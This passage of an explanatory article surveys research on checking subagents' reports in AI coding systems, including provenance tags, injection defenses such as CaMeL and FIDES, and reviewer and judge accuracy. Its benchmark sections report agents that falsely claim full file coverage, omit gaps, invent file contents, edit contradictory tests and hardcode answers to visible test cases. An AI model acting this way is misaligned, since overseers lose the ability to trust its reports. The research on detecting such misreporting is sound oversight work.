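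A signature check contributes little to detecting faults. Suppose B catches 80% of C's faults. If A then checks only the signature, the remaining 20% reach A's finished product, however strong the cryptography. If A runs its own test that catches 60% of faults, and its misses are independent of B's, the share falls to 8% (0.20 × 0.40). The misses may not be independent, though. If A, B and C all run on the same model, they may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault. The paper lists this dependence on a few models, which it calls "cognitive monoculture", among its security threats. It also warns that a malicious agent could use injected instructions to subvert the AI critics that verify its work.

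The framework also relies on incentives. B is liable to A for C's failures, and agents may post a financial stake that they lose if their work is bad. This could influence a company that sells agents' services. But a subagent that exists for ten minutes inside a coding harness has no money or reputation to lose, so the company running it bears the cost.

Cryptographic proofs of computation, which the paper also proposes, would reduce the need for trust. They can show that a given program ran correctly on a given input without revealing the input. A would then know that a test program ran and what it returned, but not whether it was the right test. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs add delay and require more computation.

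Inside a single coding harness, the parent, A, can usually check C's work more simply, by inspecting C's tags or re-running its tests without relying on B. The same company owns every agent, and the harness may already store C's transcript. The paper gives code with suitable tests as an example of an outcome the delegator can verify directly. The chain of attestations makes more sense when B is an outside service that won't share its records.

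### A return contract in MS-Eval

A parent agent can also specify in advance what evidence a subagent must return. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 166 mostly office and research tasks, includes such a rule in one set of instructions for the parent. The parent may reuse a subagent's output only if it meets a "named versioned return contract". The parent must preserve facts, file paths, resource identifiers, digests (hashes), provenance and verification results without silently reshaping them.

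In the benchmark's model plan for a literature survey, five subagents each read one paper and return a record with the paper's identifier, the provenance of its facts, the number of sections and a note of anything missing or conflicting. The parent confirms that each of the five identifiers appears exactly once before it computes any statistics. Two more subagents then produce a spreadsheet and a presentation, read their own files back, and return the file paths with the results of that check. In a coding version of this plan, each record could include the branch, commit, test command, number of tests and known gaps.

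When a contract sets out fields for the subagent's report, an empty "commit" field is easier to notice than a missing sentence would be. Rules can also compare the field values. But the subagent fills in the fields, so they remain claims until somebody checks them against the harness's records.

*MS-Eval* compares four styles of delegation, but no two differ only in the contract, so the comparison doesn't measure the contract's effect. The instructions for general-purpose subagents mention digests and provenance. Those for specialized subagents use neither word and tell the parent to trust any output that satisfies the contract. The specialized version scored higher overall, but it also used different subagents, so its higher score isn't reliable evidence about the effect of either wording.

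The failures in the specialized version suggest that a contract alone is weak protection. Across eight models, delegation failed in 124 cases on a task that a single agent had solved. Ding and colleagues attribute more than half of these cases to failures, or corrupted or unverified outputs, that passed from one agent to the next. In one case, a data analyst subagent stopped after a few steps and returned a summary that had lost information. The subagents that built the spreadsheet, the notes and the email all relied on that summary, and the task failed.

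### Labels that follow untrusted data

Another kind of provenance tracks data through an agent to guard against prompt injection, in which a model is tricked into treating text from a web page, email or file as an instruction. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a short program of tool calls. The other extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted recipients. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and could, for instance, block a confidential file from being sent to an address that came from a stranger's email.

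*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to data. The integrity label records whether the data is trustworthy enough to influence an action, and the confidentiality label records who may see it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then pass the text to another tool without reading any instructions hidden in it.

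Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email, banking and travel booking, with malicious instructions planted in the data. CaMeL completed most of the tasks with its protections on, though fewer than an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues found that hiding untrusted text in variables let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely. These results measure how well agents resist injected instructions and how much useful work they can still do, but not whether the defenses catch an agent falsely reporting that it finished a task.

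CaMeL is explicitly not designed to stop attacks that make an assistant summarize an email wrongly without changing which tools run or where data goes. A subagent's false report that "all tests pass" can also leave both unchanged. If the subagent read only the company's own files, its report could be labeled fully trusted and still be wrong. A parent agent could use the labels for a narrower purpose, such as preventing a report that draws on an outside web page from triggering a deployment.

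### Auditing the missing indexes

In the database example, the parent asked for indexes on `release` and received the words "Done, all tests pass." The harness's tag for the test run might look like this:

```
agent:         subagent 1
command:       run-tests --match index
started from:  main, commit 9f2a
tested:        commit 7c1e, no unsaved changes
input hashes:  test files b03d
output hash:   e418 ("2 passed")
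time:          14:02:10 to 14:02:13
exit status:   0
```

An auditor can set the report's claims against this tag and the rest of the tool-call record:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The requested work is done | The indexes are in a copy of `main`; nothing changed on `release` | Contradicted |
| The tests that ran passed | 2 tests passed, exit status 0 | Supported |
| All tests pass | 223 of the 225 tests never ran | Unresolved, with a support gap |

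The subagent had no grounds for saying "All tests pass", although nothing contradicts the claim, since the other 223 tests might have passed. Two simple rules would have stopped the report without a model judge. One compares the starting branch with the branch in the parent's brief, and the other compares the number of tests run with the number expected. A rule that checked only the exit status would have accepted the result. A signature on the tag would also have been valid, since every field in it is accurate.

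Like a re-run check, the audit would not detect an index that the parent had left off its list. This tag also contains nothing about the production database. Once the subagent moves its changes to `release`, the full test run there needs its own tag.

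## Experiments on what agents report after delegating

Researchers can audit hundreds of agents' reports at once if they define a complete job in advance. Smyth and colleagues did this with OverclaimBench, a set of tasks in which an agent reviews files and then reports how it scoped the review. They also ran a controlled comparison between agents that had to use subagents and agents that could not.

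### How OverclaimBench measures a review

The benchmark has five scenarios. In each, the agent writes a one-page brief on files that contain planted defects.

| Scenario | Files to review | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | Full card numbers stored and returned |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm with its response switched off |
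| Release check on a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch request that checks permission for only the first account |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | An incorrect proof step |
| Planning a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job that reports success while failing |

The tasks are long but feasible. The largest file collection fills 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, so lack of space can't explain why those models left files unopened. No tool is broken, and the prompt doesn't push the agent to claim success. Each proprietary model ran in its vendor's command-line tool, such as Claude Code or Codex. Four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, ran in Claude Code.

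A script measures coverage from the tool calls. It finds the lines that occur in only one file of the collection, and counts a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in a tool's output, whether the main agent or a subagent made the call. This rule is generous. In one proof review, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol said it had read all 240 proofs, and the run counts as complete even though 43% of the lines never reached the model.

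If any file remains untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) compares the agent's final reply and saved report with the coverage figures. It labels the run an *admission* if the agent disclosed the gap, an *omission* if the agent left it out, and an *explicit overclaim* if the agent claimed to have read in full files that it never opened. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and explicit overclaims together "misleading". The model labeled every incomplete run eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, which doesn't affect the misleading total. This consistency doesn't prove that the labels are correct, but the labeling task was fairly narrow because the script had already established which files the agent opened.

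The researchers also tested the planted defects. For each one, they listed every file and line that a reader needs to recognize it. A defect passed if a model given only those files reported it, and did not report it after the researchers repaired it. If the defect spanned several files, the model also had to fail to report it when any of them was missing.

### What the agents reported

Twelve models produced 1,140 reviews. Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of them, or 67.9%. In these incomplete reviews, agents explicitly claimed full coverage in 409, did not mention the unopened files in 213, and admitted the gap in 152. The first two groups were misleading and made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all reviews. The misleading share of incomplete reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

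Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read all 221 modules of the payments service and that this was "not a sample". It had never opened 46 of them, including the one that contained the defect it missed.

Omissions are harder to catch with a simple rule, because every sentence in the report can be true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had left 85 of them unopened, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. xAI's Grok-4.6 produced 54 omissions and only 8 explicit overclaims, so a script that searched its reports for false claims of full coverage would have missed most of its misleading reviews. An agent can also be specific about what it didn't read. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 stated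 that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap".

Leaving files unopened made the reviews worse. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had received all the necessary lines, but only 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. Explicit overclaimers missed 58.2% of the defects in their collections, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The two groups had different mixes of scenarios, so the gap doesn't reflect only honesty or effort. Agents that admitted a gap let their users know that the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of those runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot.

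The 32.4% also shows the limit of a coverage audit, since those agents had opened every file. In a separate test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In some runs, the model restated the wrong step correctly, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log would show that the model had opened the proof, but not that it had checked the argument as written.

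### The same reviews with and without subagents

In the main test, agents chose whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 never did. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 left reviews incomplete, they explicitly claimed full coverage in 56% of the reviews with subagents and 74% of those without. But how often they delegated varied with the scenario, so this difference could come from the tasks.

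Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model worked through each of the five scenarios 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with subagents prohibited, for 1,200 new runs. The prompts differed only in that instruction. All 600 runs that required subagents started at least one, and none of the runs that prohibited them did.

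| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 600 |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews that touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Gap admitted | 66 | 12 |
| Gap omitted | 69 | 85 |
| Full coverage falsely claimed | 207 | 98 |
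| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Users were less likely to receive a misleading report when the agent used subagents. About 183 of 600 runs (31%) with subagents produced one, compared with about 276 of 600 (46%) without. The last row shows a higher rate with subagents because it covers only incomplete reviews, of which there were 195 with subagents (93.8% misleading) and 342 without (80.7% misleading).

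Delegation reduced incomplete reviews by 43%, but admissions of incompleteness fell by 82%, from 66 to 12. The agents disclosed few of the gaps that remained.

A user sees only the report, and one that mentioned no gap deserved more trust after delegation, though still not much. Without subagents, 276 of 534 such reports (52%) were misleading, compared with 183 of 588 (31%) with subagents. These counts assume that every review that touched all the files had no gap to mention.

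The remaining gaps were also smaller with subagents. The averages in the table imply that a typical incomplete review left about 8% of the files untouched with subagents and about 23% without them. Agents may be more likely to overlook a small gap, which could explain the fall in admissions. In the main test, however, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This is evidence against gap size as the full explanation. But it only covers explicit claims, and the fall in admissions also involved more omissions.

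Most of the rise in the misleading share came from the Claude models, where it went from 65% of incomplete reviews (103 of 159) to 88% (75 of 85). For the GPT-5.6 models, the share was already 95% (173 of 183) and rose to 98% (108 of 110).

Only Sonnet 5 produced more misleading reports with subagents (48) than without (45). With subagents, it reported 54% of the planted defects, up from 28%, and its incomplete reviews fell from 74 to 57. But the number of incomplete reviews it admitted were incomplete fell from 29 to 9. Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews with subagents, so its misleading share of 83% represents five runs.

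### Where the false account began

The experiment can't identify which agent introduced the false account. Suppose a parent agent reports that its team read all 240 proofs, but 40 remain unopened. The parent may have assigned only 200 proofs and forgotten the rest. Or it may have assigned all 240 to subagents, one of which skipped 40 and reported them as read. Or a subagent may have disclosed that it skipped 40, and the parent left this out of its summary. All three cases look the same because the coverage script pools what all the agents read, and the judge receives only the final work.

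These failures need different checks. A script can find proofs that the parent never assigned by comparing its assignments with the full list of files. Only an audit of a subagent's tool calls will show that it skipped files it said it had read. To find a warning that the parent left out, someone has to compare the parent's summary with the subagents' reports.

When the records are pooled, a report can also count as an overclaim because of evidence in a subagent's transcript that the parent never saw. An agent working alone has the evidence against its claim in its own context. The final report misleads the user just as much in both cases, but after delegation the parent may have accurately repeated what a subagent told it.

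*AppSci-Bench* (2026) studied systems in which a parent passed coding work to a subagent that saw only the parent's written brief. When a build failed, the researchers checked whether the parent had obtained the missing detail, whether it had passed the detail on, and whether the subagent had ignored it. In 29 of 292 builds, the parent had a required detail but never passed it on. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that a weaker subagent's report to its parent usually didn't mention that a forged file lacked provenance, whereas a parent that opened the file itself would mention it.

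OverclaimBench also doesn't test whether a check leads to a correction. Nobody showed an agent the list of files it had missed and asked it to continue, so it's unknown whether the agent would have read them, narrowed its claim or repeated it. The coverage script's recall and precision as a check weren't measured either, because the researchers used its output as the truth. Outside a benchmark, the script would need a list of the files that a task requires, which a file review supplies but a request to restore missing database indexes doesn't.

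### How far the rates apply

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to agent work in general. Simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming, so the researchers made the collections larger, nested the folders and spread the evidence for defects across several files. Real projects often have these features, but the rates apply to demanding reviews, not typical work. Yang and colleagues also found unfaithful claims in real coding sessions, so the benchmark is probably not the only cause of the behaviour.

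The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which could bias the results against that model or its maker. Repeating five scenarios many times improves the estimates for those scenarios but provides little evidence about others. Task selection affects the comparison between required and prohibited subagents less, because both groups did the same work. The difference between the groups could still be larger or smaller for tasks that are harder to divide than a set of files.

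The agents may also have recognized that they were being tested. If they report more honestly when they suspect a test, the measured rates are too low. Smyth and colleagues release the collections only to vetted researchers, to keep the planted defects out of future training data, so other teams can't easily repeat the experiment.

### Reports checked against the finished work

An agent can open every relevant file and still make a false claim about the program it delivers. *AgentSWE*, the benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, includes an audit of 61 final reports. The researchers compared each report with the coding agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received. They counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it. AI systems proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed them.

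| | Reports | Contradicted by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial work or failure | 21 | 0 |

Four of the nine concerned code that the agent described as working or verified but had never run in its final form. In another case, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and said that all its citations led to a source. One round earlier, a judge had given both trial cases 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. False claims therefore don't always exaggerate success, even when the agent reports that the work is complete. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had become worse.

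None of the 21 admissions of unfinished work was contradicted, which suggests that a parent agent can usually act on such admissions straight away and spend its effort checking reports that claim success. But the sample is small. If the reports were independent, a true contradiction rate of up to about 13% would still be compatible with finding none. The builders also worked alone, so the audit doesn't show whether a parent would pass on a subagent's admission.

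The other 31 claims of completion could still describe bad software, because failing hidden test cases didn't count against a report if the agent had described its own testing correctly. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Qwen3.6, for example, wrote a database program that recognized phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries prepared for them. The program scored as high as 99 during development and then failed all six hidden cases, but an accurate report of its development score would have passed the audit.

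*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a stricter test. It compared agents' claims of completion on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, with the final contents of the databases. Among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. This is a reason to check easy tasks too, although Smyth and colleagues suggest that overclaiming becomes more tempting as work gets harder or more tedious, since a claim takes little effort either way.

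### Tasks that cannot be completed

Researchers can also give an agent a task it cannot honestly complete and see whether it says so. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle such as a broken file reader or a document that did not exist. They call a final report "upward deception" if it makes the task look successful when the record of the agent's actions shows that the task failed. This definition does not require judging the agent's intent, and an agent that says it guessed or made up a substitute counts as honest.

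The agents concealed obstacles often, by these measures:

| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average across models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered without saying so | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Used the similar file instead | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
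| There is no download tool | Invented the file's contents and saved them | 22.3% | 5.0–42.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Invented the file's contents and saved them | 45.0% | 0–70.0% |

The invented files are particularly dangerous in delegated work because they pass a parent's check that the requested file exists, with the right name and in the right folder. If other subagents then use such a file, their work will rest on invented data, even if each of them reports accurately.

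Two changes to the instructions reduced concealment in the three models that Guo and colleagues tested further. Some tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Return contracts also prescribe the form of a subagent's answer. Guo and colleagues didn't test them, but a contract with no field for "could not do this" may create the same pressure to fill in something. The second change, telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, lowered concealment by 33 to 48 points, but 25% to 50% of the cases remained.

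These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, on reading and searching tasks rather than code changes. Newer evidence is mixed. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and the model never hid the failure in 36 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of hidden failures in that setup could be as high as about 8%. In nine runs the model edited the contradictory test and declared the task done, but said in its report that it had changed the test. Labeling based only on the tool record marked all nine reports as false, so an audit that ignores a report's wording can wrongly flag an honest agent.

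*DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when it introduced incentives to mislead than under neutral instructions, in all three of its task types. In one case, the agent recognized the defect in its work, then relied on limited tests to overstate how much it had completed. A parent agent that writes "this must pass before the release" into a brief may be creating a similar incentive.

Training can make agents more candid about some obstacles. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document did not exist, probably because of OpenAI's measures against deception, according to Guo and colleagues. But it still concealed a broken file reader in 62.5% of cases. Smyth and colleagues note that before OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models, it had reported training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading accounts in 93.6% of their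 incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench's main test. One possible reason is that a broken tool returns an error message, while a file that an agent never opens leaves nothing in its context to report.

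## Experiments that add a check to the work

Researchers can measure how much a check helps by running the same tasks with and without it, or by applying it to work they already know to be right or wrong. No published experiment appears to randomise whether coding subagents' results are checked. The closest evidence comes from coding agents that work alone and from chains of agents that do tasks other than software development.

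### Twenty requests on one codebase

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, and comes with tests that the agent never sees. The agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, working on the code left from earlier requests, and nobody tells it whether that code passed.

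On average, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. A chain counts as complete if, after request 20, the last one, the repository passes the project's own tests and every hidden test in the chain that still applies. Earlier mistakes don't count if the agent has fixed them by then. Under a stricter count, in which every request must pass straight away and no working test may ever break, the average was 39%.

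Multiplying the success rates of individual requests accounts for much of the gap between 95% and 51%. An agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent requests right would get all of them right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), even if no mistake made a later request harder.

Giving an agent the same request on different starting code provides better evidence that mistakes spread. Requests that followed an undetected mistake failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on the agent's faulty code than on the developers' code from the same stage. Whether the agent had written the code mattered little by comparison. When agents built on their own code that had passed the hidden tests, their success rate on the next request was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher than on the developers' code.

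### What a bare rejection recovers

Cuadron and Gupta then added a check. Whenever one of the first 19 requests left a hidden test failing, they sent the agent that request again in a fresh conversation, with a message that external verification had failed. The agent had one round to repair the code before the next request arrived. A chain could include several rejections, one for each failed request.

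| | Chains completed, no check | Chains completed, with check | Chains in which a working test broke, no check | Chains in which a working test broke, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Average of all ten | 50.6% | 59.4% | 35.4% | 40.8% |

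Completion rose for every model, although three of the gains were small enough to be due to chance. About 41% of chains still ended incomplete, so more than four-fifths of the original loss remained.

The main reason is that the agent learned from the message only that something was wrong. It had already submitted the work as finished, often after its own tests passed, and now had to find a mistake it had missed. On average, repair rounds fixed about 41% of newly failing tests, compared with about 18% that agents fixed during later work without being told about them. The repairs also broke other things (last two columns), because an agent in a fresh conversation had to work out the code again before changing it. Finally, the rules excluded some failures from repair. Request 20 never got a repair round, and a failure in the project's original tests did not trigger a message.

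More specific feedback helped more than repetition. When the message named the failing tests, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 44.5% of its failed requests in one round. With the bare message, it fully repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% after four. These rates are lower than the share of individual tests repaired, because one request can have several failing tests. Naming the tests also led to larger changes, and 12.0% of those rounds broke a working test, compared with 7.2% for the bare message.

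Cuadron and Gupta also measured the effect of false alarms by rejecting correct work at random. The agent kept its conversation from one request to the next, and every request had to pass before the chain could continue. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 100 chains without a check and 64 with a perfect one. It also completed 64 when the check wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, but only 53 when it rejected half of them. A check can therefore be useful despite some false alarms, at least if the agent retains enough context to leave correct code alone. When each request started a new conversation, a check that rejected half of the correct submissions gave Claude Opus 5.5 no benefit.

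The experiment resembles delegation in that each new conversation starts with existing code but not the reasoning behind it, much as a parent agent receives a subagent's files. But no parent agent divided up the work, and no agent reported to another. Many of the projects were small, and the check was better than most teams could build because its hidden tests matched the request exactly. Cuadron and Gupta's advice to send a verifier's verdict directly to the subagent, rather than only to the parent, is sensible but untested.

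### Models as reviewers

Few teams have hidden tests, so a parent agent might ask another model to review a subagent's code. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models in this role. Each reviewed 1,090 pairs of implementations. The same model had written both implementations in a pair for the same request, but only one was correct. The reviewers didn't know which model had written the code, and they could write and run their own tests. They judged correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

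The average combines two kinds of error. The Claude, GLM and Kimi reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT reviewers rejected more of the wrong code, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling wrong implementations from correct ones, rejecting about 23% of the wrong ones and 8% of the correct ones. At those rates, if it reviewed 1,000 subagent results of which 50 were wrong, it would reject about 12 of the wrong results and about 74 correct ones, so only about one in seven rejections would be right.

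Acceptance rates also depended on which model wrote the code. The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong implementations. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller bias of the same kind. A parent agent that reviews code from subagents running on its own model may therefore be a particularly poor check.

These were difficult cases, because each wrong implementation came from an agent that had submitted it as finished. A parent agent faces similar cases, since subagents usually fix the errors they notice before they report. Models do better in other tests. *Veritas* (2026) describes an agent that writes a verifier for each task instead of judging the solution directly. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, its verdicts scored 0.741 for agreement with the known outcomes, where 1 is perfect. When the designers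 stopped telling the agent what evidence its verifier would receive, the number of solutions left without a verdict rose from 15 to 46. The two experiments used different tasks and different wrong solutions, so they can't show whether writing a verifier works better than reviewing the code.

### Judges and confident reports

A parent agent also acts as a judge when it decides whether to believe a subagent's report. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani tested such judgments on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final database with the required result. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed, and in 616 of those the agent claimed success in its closing message. For example, one airline agent announced a refund that wasn't in the database.

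Five models then judged a sample of runs under five sets of instructions. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best judge reached 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not improve the score.

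Confident language was part of the problem. Three of the five judges rated runs that ended in confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted trouble. That comparison includes some real successes, but even among runs that failed, all five judges tended to rate those that claimed success as more complete than those that admitted failure. A parent agent that relies on such a judge would trust subagents less when they admit failure than when they falsely claim success.

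Wording explains only some of the problem, because removing the closing message raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge, just from 0.58 to 0.64. A parent agent therefore can't solve the problem by hiding the last paragraph of a report from the judge.

Advani did better with a much simpler method, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in past runs. It scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If a team reviewed the 10% of runs that the classifier ranked as most likely to be false successes, it would catch 72% of all false successes, and half of the reviewed runs would be real cases.

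The paper's comparison of that 72% with 13% for the best judge is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's cases and nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its cases could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are a better comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

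The results on AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps, are also limited because the sample contained no successful runs. A classifier trained on the order of the agents' tool calls scored 0.95 there, but it only had to separate failures that agents reported as successes from failures that they admitted, which the agents' own status messages already show. The score therefore doesn't measure how well the classifier finds bad work among good work. The lack of successful runs also makes the judges' low AppWorld scores weak evidence against them. They had to say whether each task was complete, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

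Neither benchmark involved subagents. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.69 or lower. A software team would need labelled reports from its own agents, and even then the classifier would only flag reports for a proper check.

A check on the outcome does not depend on how the agent words its report. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty systems, includes a task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 17 runs, agents reported 11 times that they had resolved the fault, and the outcome checks rejected all 11 reports. Each of these agents had seen a test succeed in the brief interval before the fault returned. Anyone who re-ran the same test once during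 such an interval would have made the same mistake.

### Checking early and checking late

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) compared checking each handoff with checking only the finished product when several agents work in sequence on financial analysis. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

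The researchers seeded 346 errors across 140 questions by changing numbers in the first agent's output. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the main comparison, all four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program checked numbers against reference data and allowed a difference of 2%.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after every handoff |
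|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of seeded errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's comparison changed both when the checks ran and whether they could correct errors, which weakens their conclusion that when a team checks matters more than whether it checks. The checks between agents sent corrections to the next agent, while the end check ran after the last agent and could not correct anything, so the difference of 2.3 points is probably chance. Nobody tested an end check that returned the report for repair, which might have done much better.

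A separate experiment gives more direct evidence about when to check. Its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o looked for the seeded errors without access to the filings. GPT-4o found 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the final report. The number-matching program's detection rate fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Wrong figures become harder to recognise once another agent has used them in a calculation. But both checkers' rates are percentages of all 346 errors at every stage, so part of the decline could come from errors that later agents had dropped from the text.

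The reduction to 16.2% came from three checks, one at each handoff, but the one after the researcher did nearly all the work. It detected 75.4% of the errors, and all three together detected 76.9%. Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for how many errors should survive, which multiplies the share that escapes each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The multiplication assumes that the three checks miss errors independently, but they mostly missed the same ones, so 23.1% of the errors escaped all three, more than twice the prediction. Only 16.2% reached the final report, because some undetected errors disappeared before then.

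Detecting an error also didn't guarantee a repair. The checks intervened 266 times and wrongly rejected a correct value only once. But in 87 cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it, and the resulting gaps in the report help explain the lower consistency score. Repair also mattered in *VERAS* (2026), a system that searches for solutions to planning and scheduling problems. The researchers tested it on six hard tasks, too few for the exact numbers to mean much. The full system solved five. It solved two when they disabled the step that sends a rejected plan back for repair, and none when they removed the isolated agent that looks for violated constraints.

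The financial result probably carries over best to subagents that gather facts. If a research subagent invents a function name, the parent agent can search the code for it before a second subagent relies on it. The check worked so well in finance partly because it had the correct answers to compare against. A parent can look up a file path or a test count, but it usually has no reference answer for a design judgment. A late check may also work better on code than on prose, because a call to a function that doesn't exist still fails when someone runs the finished program, while a wrong figure in a paragraph produces no error.

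The coding chains offer some support for early checks. In the version where agents kept their conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after a failed one. The mistakes that agents repaired may have been milder, so the repair may not account for the whole difference. Cuadron and Gupta also didn't test chains checked only at the end, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

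Some designs introduce checks before any code is written. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) looks for invented programming interfaces and invalid file paths in the specification and plan. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has the planner write the checks for each subtask in advance. If a check fails, the agent that did the subtask receives the reason and tries again. In delegated coding, having the planner write the checks would keep the subagent from choosing its own test, but it wouldn't catch a requirement the planner got wrong.

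### Graphs that connect claims to evidence

A reviewer who wants to check a subagent's claim must first find the relevant part of the log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps with this search. It runs beside an agent in Codex and copies the session's records. A model then groups the records into steps and draws labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". The reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to a file, a command or a test.

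In one case study, an agent added a shortest-path function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The agent checked how similar functions handle missing nodes only after its code had passed the tests. It then added a safeguard and another test. The final message mentioned one passing test run, but the provenance graph showed which test covered the original function and which covered the safeguard.

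Kim and colleagues report no measure of accuracy. They present two case studies, one on this function and one on air-quality data, and in both the agent found and fixed its own mistakes. The paper shows that the graph can make evidence easier to find, but not that it helps reviewers catch more false claims. Researchers could test this by planting false claims in a set of reports and comparing reviewers who have the graph with reviewers who have only the log. A model draws the links, so they may be wrong, and Kim and colleagues call the graph an aid to auditing rather than a source of truth. For delegated work, the tool would also have to collect every subagent's session, which neither case study tested.

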